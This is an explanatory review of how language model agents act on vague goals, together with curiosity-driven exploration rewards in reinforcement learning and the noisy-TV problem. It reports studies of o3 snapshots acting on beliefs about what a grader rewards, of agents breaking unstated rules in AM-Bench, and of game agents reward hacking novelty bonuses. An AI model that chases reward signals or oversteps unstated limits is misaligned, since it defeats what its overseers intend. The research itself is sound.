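# What language model agents do when given vague or open-ended goals

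## What does a vague goal leave an agent to decide?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes actions as well as writing text. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, and it can work for a long time without further human input. People mostly give agents specific tasks, but they also give them vague ones, such as "improve this", "explore" or "do what you want".

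A goal is *underspecified* if the instruction leaves out something an observer would need to judge success, such as the measure, the scope or the stopping point. It is *open-ended* if there is no final state at which the agent is done. "Book a flight" is underspecified but not open-ended, because the task is over once the flight is booked. "Keep this website running" is open-ended even if the owner spells out the details. "Improve this codebase" is both. In all three cases the agent has to supply something missing from its instructions, and it is unclear where the agent gets it.

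### How an agent works

A language model takes in a stretch of text, split into fragments that engineers call tokens, and gives every possible next token a score. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick depends on a setting called the temperature, $T$. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, more than 99% of the time at 0.2, and always at 0. Low temperatures therefore make repeated runs look alike, so when a researcher reports that a model did the same thing every time, a low temperature may be part of the reason.

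An agent needs more software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, to give it tools, memory and repeated turns. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop step by step for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The scaffold combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

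The loop ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool. This basic mechanism doesn't check whether the job is finished. That hardly matters for "add a diagram to the README file", because the user and the model will probably agree on when the task is done. An open-ended goal has a less clear endpoint, so the work ends whenever the model happens to stop calling tools.

The standing instructions are mostly in the *system prompt*, which the agent's builder writes and the user may never see. Codex gives each piece of its prompt a role. System messages carry the most weight, followed by developer messages, user messages, and the model's own earlier messages. So a three-word request reaches the model along with a lot of other text that can outrank it, and some of what looks like the agent's own choice may come from that text.

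Between calls, the model retains only what the scaffold puts back into the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. As a conversation nears this limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Agents can also write notes to files and read them later. Anthropic describes Claude keeping tallies this way over thousands of game steps while playing Pokémon. When a goal is vague and the agent writes down its interpretation, that note comes back as input, so a guess from the first hour can influence the rest of the run.

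### What training leaves behind

In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting human writing well requires modelling the people in it, including their goals and manner. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and making harmful ones less likely. In the paper's account, this produces one character, the Assistant, drawn from the many the model learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains.

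Post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $s$. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and $\theta$ is the model's billions of adjustable numbers. A *reward* is a score for what the model did, and training shifts $\theta$ to make actions that lead to high scores more probable. The reward usually comes from the task, such as points in a game or passing software tests, and researchers call this kind extrinsic. Curiosity research adds an intrinsic reward, which the algorithm computes from the agent's own experience, for instance from how badly the agent predicted what it would see next.

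After training, a language model's parameters $\theta$ normally stay fixed and it receives no reward. If a user tells an agent to explore, the agent is not rewarded for exploring, and finding something new does not change its policy. It does what earlier rewards made probable. In curiosity experiments, reward keeps changing the game-playing agents while they explore, so applying findings from those agents to language models requires accounting for this difference.

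An agent given a vague goal may fill the gap with its own idea of what would score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents that implied opposite things about what a grader rewards, then compared how the copies behaved. The difference between the copies, in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewards, was larger in late snapshots than in early ones. A model can evidently act on an idea of what would score well even when nothing is scoring it. However, the snapshots were not a finished product, and researchers disagree about what motivations training on reward generally produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several candidates,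 including the pursuit of reward for its own sake, a bundle of context-dependent habits, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal.

### Four kinds of vague instruction

The extreme case is an agent with no task at all. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a system prompt that included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's last response in one cycle became its opening note in the next, so the run continued even if the agent finished something. The agents could store memories across cycles and message the operator. Two details of the set-up limit what the experiment can show. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", so agents that explored were partly following instructions. Szeider also set temperatures between 0.0 and 0.2, so agreement among a model's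 three runs is weaker evidence of a settled disposition than it would be at higher temperatures.

An agent can also be asked to choose its own goal. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, had a small model, Qwen3-4B, first write down a task, then solve it and store a summary. Only the choice of task was open-ended, because each task, once written down, was an ordinary goal that the agent could finish. Over many unsupervised runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for finding square numbers. When it failed to record a finished task, it sometimes set itself the same one again.

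The goal "Make the code better" gives an agent a direction but no way to measure improvement. *From Restructuring to Stabilization (2026)* uses a similar prompt, "Refactor this code for improved readability", where refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does. A narrower version adds "especially with respect to identifier naming", meaning the names programmers give to variables and functions. This tells the model what to focus on, but the model must still decide what makes a name good and how many names to change.

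The result of a goal like "maximise the bank balance" of a simulated shop is easy to measure, but the agent must still decide what to stock, how to price it and whether to mislead a supplier. It must also decide how high a balance is enough, because a balance can always be higher. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when a task is clear but the limits on how to do it are unstated. The agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, about as often as with full instructions, but they did not keep to the unstated rules in any of those runs. The researchers had deliberately placed off-limits tools within reach, which partly explains this result. When the instructions included the rules, agents complied in 98.7% of runs, so they were able to follow them.

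### "Improve this codebase"

Suppose the owner of a small online shop hands its code to an agent with those three words. They leave open:

- what counts as better;
- what the agent may change (one file or all of them, the features customers see, the outside libraries the code depends on);
- when to stop.

The code contains a forty-line function that interprets the dates customers type in. An agent that takes "better" to mean easier to read will split it into short functions with descriptive names, without changing its behaviour, and stop when a newcomer could follow it.

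If the agent takes "better" to mean harder to break, it keeps the function, adds checks for malformed dates and writes thirty tests that record the function's current behavior. It has no clear point at which to stop, because it can always write another test. The agent may then use the number of tests as a *proxy measure*, a countable quantity that it treats as success because nobody defined success.

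"Better" could also mean less code to maintain. In that case, the agent should replace the function with a one-line library call and accept that a few unusual date formats will come out differently.

An experienced programmer might defend any of these, but the owner cannot have them all. The thirty tests would require behaviour that the library changes, and improving the forty lines is pointless if they are going to be deleted.

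Such conflicts occur in real projects. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability? (2026)* examines 403 proposed changes in which agents tried to make open-source code more readable. The agents mostly simplified logic and improved documentation, yet by the study's measures, maintainability often fell and complexity often rose. Those measures are only a rough guide to how readable people find code, so some of the code may well have become clearer even though its scores got worse. Whether such a change counts as an improvement depends on how one interprets the goal.

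An agent may also have to decide when to stop. *Your Wish Is My Commit (2026)* uses refactoring as its test case because the work has no natural end. It describes agents that keep editing when a user repeats the request, even after the code no longer needs changes. A careful prompt can make some of these decisions for the agent. The basic prompt in *From Cosmetic to Structural (2026)* confines the agent to one file and forbids new dependencies and changes to the program's output. It then tells the agent to check the result, return to planning if new maintainability issues appear, and otherwise stop. These instructions set the scope, but the model does the checking, so whether the code is better and whether the work is finished still depend on what the model counts as an issue.

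### Answers nobody stated and answers nobody has

The shop's owner may have had a specific problem in mind, such as slow pages, and not mentioned it. In that case, her request had a right answer. If she had nothing specific in mind, there was no right answer until the agent supplied one. Her request would read the same in both cases, and the agent may be unable to tell them apart.

Most research on underspecification concerns cases like the owner with slow pages, where someone wants something specific but doesn't fully state it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis (2026)* calls a query underspecified when the query and its context do not uniquely determine the *intended* sequence of actions, which assumes that someone intended one. *LHAW (2026)* starts from complete tasks and removes information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context.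 Huang and colleagues do much the same with 48 tasks, and use the original task as the standard throughout. In one task, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary, and then a request that names the file without saying what to produce.

In Huang and colleagues' 20,160 runs, agents completed 77.0% of fully specified tasks, 25.9% of those with an ambiguous goal and 13.8% of those with a missing one. An agent that sensibly summarised a file would fail if the hidden answer was a line count, so these figures measure guessing as much as ability. Agents that asked a question received no reply, which also lowered the score. Huang and colleagues estimate that replies would have raised completion for missing goals to 38.0%, about half the rate for fully specified tasks. Averaged over all the kinds of missing or ambiguous information, agents asked questions in only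 8.5% to 26.6% of runs, depending on the scaffold.

Language models sometimes guess correctly what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that they met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time by default. But underspecified prompts were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, which suggests that the guesses depend on the particular model and phrasing.

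Some owners are still working out what they want, which puts them between those with a hidden answer and those with none. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. When the researchers rewrote a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained new information in 176 of 203 cases. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions. Most often the agents gave no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. Their search terms drew less on the user's words, and more of the terms appeared neither in the question nor in anything the agents had retrieved, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign of reliance on knowledge from training. The citations supported the reports'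 claims as well as before, so a user could receive a well-supported report on a somewhat different question and not realise it.

The obvious remedy is to ask the user. *ADEPTS (2025)*, a framework for agent design, has an agent respond to "optimize the code" by finding out which aspects the user cares about. This works if the user has an answer or can be helped towards one. It doesn't work for "do what you want", because the operator has deliberately chosen not to have an answer. Nobody can calculate a success rate for that instruction either, so researchers can only record what the agent does and try to explain it.

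### Novelty or habit

One explanation is that these agents have something like a drive for novelty. When free to choose, an agent would seek out whatever is new or surprising to it, as reinforcement learning agents do when they get an intrinsic reward for surprise. It should then move on from material as that material becomes familiar. If this is right, decades of research on artificial curiosity can help us understand language model agents, including how they go wrong.

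The rival explanation is that agents fall back on *default tendencies*, meaning what a given model does as a result of its training when its instructions do not settle the matter. If this is right, agents should produce familiar output, models from different developers should behave markedly differently, and results should depend strongly on the wording of the prompt. The calculators and password generators fit this explanation, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute those choices to the statistics of the training data. However, their small model from 2025 is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

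We can't tell from what an agent writes about itself whether it is acting from curiosity or habit, because developers train models to sound curious. In slides for a course on post-training, Lambert quotes Anthropic's 2024 description of "character training" for Claude 3, which aimed at traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". Nachkov and colleagues made their agent curious more simply, by asking for curiosity in the system prompt. An agent's behavior is better evidence than its claims of fascination, especially when it has to choose between something new and something habitual.

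## How does a curiosity reward work, and why does noise capture it?

The idea of a drive for novelty comes from reinforcement learning, where a researcher can write curiosity down as a formula. At each step $t$, a curious agent receives a total reward of

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

Here $r_t^{e}$ is the extrinsic reward from the task, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ weights the intrinsic reward. The oldest choice for $r_t^{i}$ is the agent's surprise. This works well in many video games, but random events stay surprising forever, so an agent trained this way can end up doing little but watch static.

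### Why reward surprise?

A reinforcement learning agent can't learn from reward until it earns some. A game with a running score gives rewards during play, but many other tasks give a single reward at the end, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used such a task, based on the game *Doom*. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest somewhere in nine rooms joined by corridors, and nothing otherwise. Even a perfect agent needs about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room.

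The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard hard test of exploration because its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million.

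An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. Schmidhuber (1991) proposed an early version in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, and later dated the idea to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). The agent has a controller, which picks actions, and a *world model*, which predicts what the agent will observe next. After each action, the controller receives a reward that grows with the world model's error, and the world model trains on what actually happened. The next time the agent does the same thing, the error is smaller and so is the reward, which is the "boredom" in the title. Training therefore pushes the controller towards situations that the world model cannot yet predict.

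If $f$ is the world model, $s_t$ the situation and $a_t$ the action, a common form of the reward is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

$$r_t^{i} = \left\| f(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \right\|^2$$

### Leaves in a breeze

When an agent sees its world as images, a model that predicts the next image has to get every pixel right. Pathak and colleagues imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can track the breeze well enough to predict where each leaf will be, so the prediction error stays high and the agent keeps collecting reward for watching, even though the agent and the leaves have no effect on each other.

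Pathak and colleagues therefore sort the causes of change in a picture into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it neither controls nor is affected by, such as the leaves. They want a reward that covers the first two and ignores the third. They train a network to reduce each picture $s$ to a short list of numbers, its *features* $\phi(s)$, and to work out which action the agent took from the features before and after a step. A network that works out the action in this way is an *inverse model*. The leaves don't help identify the action, so the training does not push the network to keep information about them.

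A second network, the forward model, takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$. The reward is the error of that prediction, multiplied by a scaling constant $\eta$:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2} \left\| \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\|^2$$

With only this reward, an agent crossed a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In *Doom*, it learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls.

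### A door and a coin

The leaves cause no problem once the features exclude them. Randomness that the agent can trigger itself is harder to remove, and a small numerical example shows why it matters.

Suppose an agent can open a door or flip a coin. The door always opens onto the same room. Each time the agent opens it, the world model's squared error halves, so the errors run 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The coin is fair. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the model predicts $p$, its average squared error is

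$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The best prediction is therefore 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. Further training cannot reduce this error. The table assumes the model already predicts 0.5.

| Visit | Door: error | Coin: error | Door: fall in error by next visit | Coin: fall in error by next visit |
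|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.03125 | 0 |
| Total over all visits | at most 2 | no limit | at most 1 | 0 |

If the reward is the error itself, the door gives more reward than the coin on the first two visits, the same on the third, and less from the fourth visit on. The total reward from the door can never exceed 2, and eight coin flips give that much. The agent therefore collects the most reward by opening the door a few times and then flipping the coin for the rest of its training.

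Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after the example of an agent watching television static. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described this flaw in his own earlier proposal, where the controller will focus on the parts of its world that nobody can predict. He proposed rewarding the *fall* in prediction error instead, which is now usually called *learning progress*. The last two columns of the table show that the door then gives reward as long as there is something left to learn about it, and the coin gives none.

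A coin can still give a small reward under this rule if the model starts out wrong about it. A model that begins by predicting 0.9 for a fair coin has an average error of 0.41, so it can gain 0.16 by learning that the coin is fair, after which the reward stops.

### Fifty-four environments and a television

Researchers did not know how often noise would matter in practice until they ran curious agents in many environments. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested them in 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. In most of these tests the agents received no extrinsic reward, and the researchers recorded game scores but did not train on them.

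They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In some games, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will get a high score. Without the signal, death only sent the agents back to the start of the game. They had seen the start many times and could predict it well, so it earned them little curiosity reward, and they learned to avoid dying.

Most of the scores rose during training. Agents using the inverse model's features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Agents using features from an untrained network with random weights did so in 70%, which suggests that these games are visually quite simple. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, so the agent kept the ball in play. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with 2,048 copies of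 the game running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matched the scores because game designers lead players forward by showing them new things. That would also explain why the curious agents scored worse than random play in a few games, such as *Atlantis*.

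A high score does not prove that an agent was exploring. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) reports an example from videos of a curious agent playing *Bank Heist*, in which a getaway car robs banks in a maze. Each time the car leaves the maze and comes back, the banks move to random places. The agent learned to drive in and out repeatedly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it visited fell sharply.

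Burda and colleagues found no such trap in the games they studied, so they built one. They used a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never reached the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents recovered with long enough training and reached the goal consistently. The reward for reaching the goal may have helped them get away from the television, and an agent with only a curiosity reward would not have had that help.

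Burda and colleagues also generalize the coin example. They define surprise as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Even a perfect model's average surprise equals the *entropy* of the outcome, a standard measure of how random it is. The reward therefore draws the agent to the most random thing it can find. A world model that is too small, or that lacks some of the relevant information, also makes errors that never go away, so the agent can be drawn to things that aren't truly random.

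### Counting visits without a counter

Another way to measure novelty, besides surprise, is to count visits. If the agent has been in state $s$ $n(s)$ times, it can receive a bonus of $1/n(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. On the hundredth visit, these are 0.01 and 0.1. The bonus requires no predictions, and it shrinks on a fixed schedule as visits accumulate, however random the state is.

That holds only if the agent can recognise a place when it returns. In a game with a detailed screen, most pictures never repeat, so most counts are 1. Some methods estimate how similar a picture is to earlier ones and turn that into an approximate count. Plain counting fails on static because every frame is a new state.

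*Random network distillation*, which Burda and colleagues introduced in the second of their 2018 papers, derives something like a visit count from a prediction error. A *target* network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, the *predictor*, trains on the agent's experience to match the target's output. Its error is low on observations like those it has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error can serve as the novelty bonus.

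The reasoning behind this design starts from a list of four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- the model has seen too few similar examples;
- the outcome is random;
- the model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task;
- the training procedure failed to find the best model available.

Prediction error is a reason to explore only when it comes from the predictor having seen few similar observations. Random network distillation removes two other sources of error: randomness in the target and a predictor too limited to learn it. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, and the predictor can be a network large enough to copy it.

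In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method reached an average score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no intrinsic reward and 4,753 for an average human. This was a record at the time for an agent without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. When Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task, so that the predictor had to forecast the next observation, the score fell to 400. The boundary between two rooms acted as a noisy television for that agent. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so nobody could predict which room the next step at the boundary would end in, and the agent kept crossing back and forth.

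The method still has limits. To finish the first level of the game, a player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut, which the agent rarely did. Noise can also still trap the agent. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* an extra action that replaced the next frame of the game with a random photograph. This trapped agents using either random network distillation or curiosity based on the inverse model. In random network distillation, the predictor can learn any one photograph, but there are so many that the agent keeps seeing new ones. The inverse model's features keep the photograph because the agent's action made it appear, so it helps the model identify that action.

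### Measuring progress

Rewarding learning progress avoids this weakness in principle, because the photographs never get easier to predict. In Schmidhuber's version, a separate module learned how large the world model's errors usually were in each situation, and the reward was the change in that estimate. He tried it in a small world of 100 states where some reactions were fixed and others random. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times as fast as with random exploration.

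For decades, rewarding learning progress was hard to do at scale. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. One difficulty is that an agent observes only its error on the latest outcome, never its average error. Suppose the model gives the coin a 0.5 chance of heads, the coin lands heads, and the model moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. An agent that treats the fall as progress receives a reward of 0.0475, though the model is no better at predicting the next flip. Later flips give at least as much reward on average. The reward for progress on the door halves at every visit, so from the fifth visit the coin again gives more reward than the door.

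*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) avoids this by testing the world model on outcomes it has not yet trained on. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large the world model's error was *before* its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the updated world model's error on a new observation, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. For the coin, the two errors are equal on average, so the reward averages zero.

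The result connects learning progress to *information gain*, which measures how much some data $D$ change what a model believes. If $p(\theta)$ describes the model's beliefs about its parameters $\theta$ beforehand and $p(\theta \mid D)$ its beliefs afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{IG} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Flipping a coin that might have two heads yields information. Flipping a coin known to be fair yields none. Computing this quantity directly is too expensive for large networks. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that their cheaper reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and that it is never smaller than a fixed multiple of it.

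They tested the method in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. It covered more of the maze than any other method when one wall flickered with random pixels, and again when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did best. In a version of *MountainCar*, a simple driving task, the learning-progress agent covered 76.5% of the possible states without noise and 67.0% with it. Curiosity based on the inverse model covered 90.9% without noise and 12.8% with it. An *ensemble* method, which rewards disagreement among several networks, covered 91.2% and 61.0%. Rewarding progress evidently reduces exploration somewhat when there is no noise to avoid. They ran each method five times and the results varied widely, so the learning-progress agent's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version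 could be chance.

### Subtracting the noise

Another remedy keeps the prediction error but subtracts the part due to chance. Uncertainty is *epistemic* if more data would remove it, and *aleatoric* if it would remain however much data one had. The door's error is all epistemic, while the coin's is all aleatoric once the model predicts 0.5.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train one network to give two outputs for each step, a prediction $\hat{s}$ and an estimate $\hat{\sigma}^2$ of how far the outcome will scatter around it. During training, the network can reduce its penalty for a bad prediction by declaring a large scatter, but the declaration carries a penalty too, so it only helps where the errors persist. For each element of the observation, the reward is

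$$(s - \hat{s})^2 - \eta\,\hat{\sigma}^2$$

averaged over all elements. With $\eta = 1$, the coin pays $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. Agents with this reward were almost unaffected by noise that stopped ordinary prediction-error agents from exploring a set of small mazes. In *Bank Heist*, the agent visited more of the maze than the one that kept driving in and out, and scored less.

The weak point is the estimate of scatter. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it may include some errors the model could still correct, and that it becomes unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where an explorer is meant to go. The estimate is also slow to learn. Hou and colleagues compared their own reward with the subtraction method on pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and some random. Their reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The subtraction method's reward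 took about 400, and until then it differed enough between the two kinds to draw an agent to the random pairs.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, arrive at a similar subtraction from a different starting point. They ask how much each update to the world model reduces its error on *everything* the agent has seen so far. Adding this up over a whole run looks expensive, but most of the terms cancel. Each experience contributes its error at the time minus its error at the end of training:

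$$r_t^{i} = e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) - e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_{\text{end}})$$

Here $e$ is the prediction error, $\theta_t$ the world model at step $t$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ the finished model. The second term is unknown during training, so another network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it. Setting that term to zero gives the original reward for surprise. Replacing it with the error after one update gives the one-flip version of learning progress, which has the fault described above.

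The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects the data that corrects the estimate.

Bhaskara and Wang compared these rewards in a 30-by-30 grid where every cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half has a fixed pattern, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern at every visit. The table gives the world model's average error on the learnable left half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent there late in training.

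| Basis of the reward | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts ($1/\sqrt{n}$) | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random walk) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a lookup table as critic | 1.91 | 32.0% |
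| Curiosity-Critic, with a network as critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Noise completely captured the agent rewarded for prediction error, and its model ended up predicting the learnable half no better than an untrained one. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress did worse than one moving at random. Schmidhuber's original design estimated expected errors with a separate module, so this result doesn't count against it. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the setup also made exploration easy for the random walk, because the grid has no walls and the agent starts right beside the learnable half.

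The last column fits Bhaskara and Wang's explanation less well than they suggest. They blame the poor result for visit counts on time wasted among the random cells, but the random walk spent even more of its time there late in training and learned far more. The lookup-table critic came second among the practical methods with only 32.0% of its time in the learnable half. Something besides the share of time must matter, perhaps how an agent spreads its visits over the cells. They have tested the method only in this grid, so its performance in visually complex worlds is unknown.

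### Disagreement and repetition

Ensembles distinguish ignorance from noise without estimating how noisy each place is. Several networks train on the same experience from different random starting points. Their predictions differ where they have seen little data. After many flips of the coin, they all predict about 0.5, so the disagreement disappears even though each network is still wrong by about 0.5 on every flip.

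Some agents use disagreement to plan, by trying out sequences of actions inside the world model before acting. Scoring each imagined step separately has a drawback: a plan that visits the same unfamiliar corridor 15 times gets full credit 15 times. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this with a reward called conditional information gain:

$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}_{<t}^{\top}\,\tilde{K}_{<t}^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_{<t}\right)$$

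$K_{tt}$ is the networks' disagreement at step $t$, and $\sigma^2 d$ is an overall allowance for noise. The last term subtracts the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the same plan already cover. Suppose the disagreement is 1 and the noise allowance is 0.1. The reward for the first visit to the corridor is then $\log 1.1$, or about 0.10. If the second step raises exactly the same disagreement, the subtracted term is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and the reward drops to $\log 0.19$, or about −1.66. The reward for a second step that exposes an unrelated gap in the model's knowledge would still be about 0.10.

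Conditional information gain approximates the information gain of the whole plan. One of the simplifications that make it practical also breaks the strict mathematical link between the two, so the evidence for the method is largely its test results. Joseph and colleagues ran it on twelve tasks in grid worlds and robot simulations, five of which had a source of noise that the agent's actions could trigger. On the three noisy grid tasks, random network distillation, inverse-model curiosity and three other methods almost never succeeded. Only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore, an earlier method that uses disagreement without the correction for repetition, kept succeeding. Conditional information gain did better than Plan2Explore on all three, and it had about ten times as many successes on one noise-free task.

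It did not perform best in every test. In a noise-free maze with obstacles, a method that seeks varied observations succeeded about twice as often. On a noisy button puzzle, a combination of two older rewards performed best, and Joseph and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. All their agents planned only about 15 steps ahead. The computation needed for the correction grows with the cube of the plan's length, so a plan ten times as long would need about a thousand times as much.

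## How else are novelty and self-assessment rewards gamed?

An agent rewarded for novelty can go wrong even without a source of noise. It can create its own novelty by repeating one action, linger near a danger in a game, or use up the novelty nearby and fail to find its way to the rest. Language models trained on their own confidence, or on agreement among their own answers, have had related problems. In nearly all these cases, the agent can raise the reward signal more easily than it can learn something. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent scores highly on a reward without doing what the designers meant to encourage.

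### Shooting at nothing

In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents in randomly generated three-dimensional mazes. The agents could move, turn and fire a weapon, the standard actions for these mazes. Agents with inverse-model curiosity learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition. Firing changed the picture in ways they predicted badly, so they earned rewards without going anywhere.

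In one test the agents had no goal to find, and the researchers scored how much of the maze each one covered. The curious agent scored 72, compared with 191 for an agent that received no reward. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training, then fell as the firing came to dominate its behavior.

Taking away the weapon barely helped, as the curious agent then scored 87, compared with 217 with no reward. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that it got stuck beside richly textured walls, because the view changes most from one step to the next when a wall is close. The agent's model evidently had not learned to predict the walls, even though they are not random.

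Their remedy measures novelty by how many steps it takes to reach a view. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen during the episode, and a network estimates whether the current view is within a few steps of anything in that memory. The agent earns a bonus only for views that are further away. Firing the weapon leaves the agent one step from where it was, however unusual the resulting image, so it earns no bonus. This agent scored 475 with the weapon and 492 without it.

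### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation, whose prediction target contains no randomness. Even so, once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The agents behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*, another Atari game.

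After watching the agent play, Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous situations keep earning a high novelty bonus because they are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. Their set-up may also have given the agent little reason to avoid danger. Dying sent it back to familiar rooms but did not end its novelty bonuses, as in their experiments without a game-over signal. They chose this design because it led to more exploration.

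They did not treat the game's own points the same way, because an agent could then have picked up a reward near the start, died on purpose, and repeated this forever.

### Losing the way back

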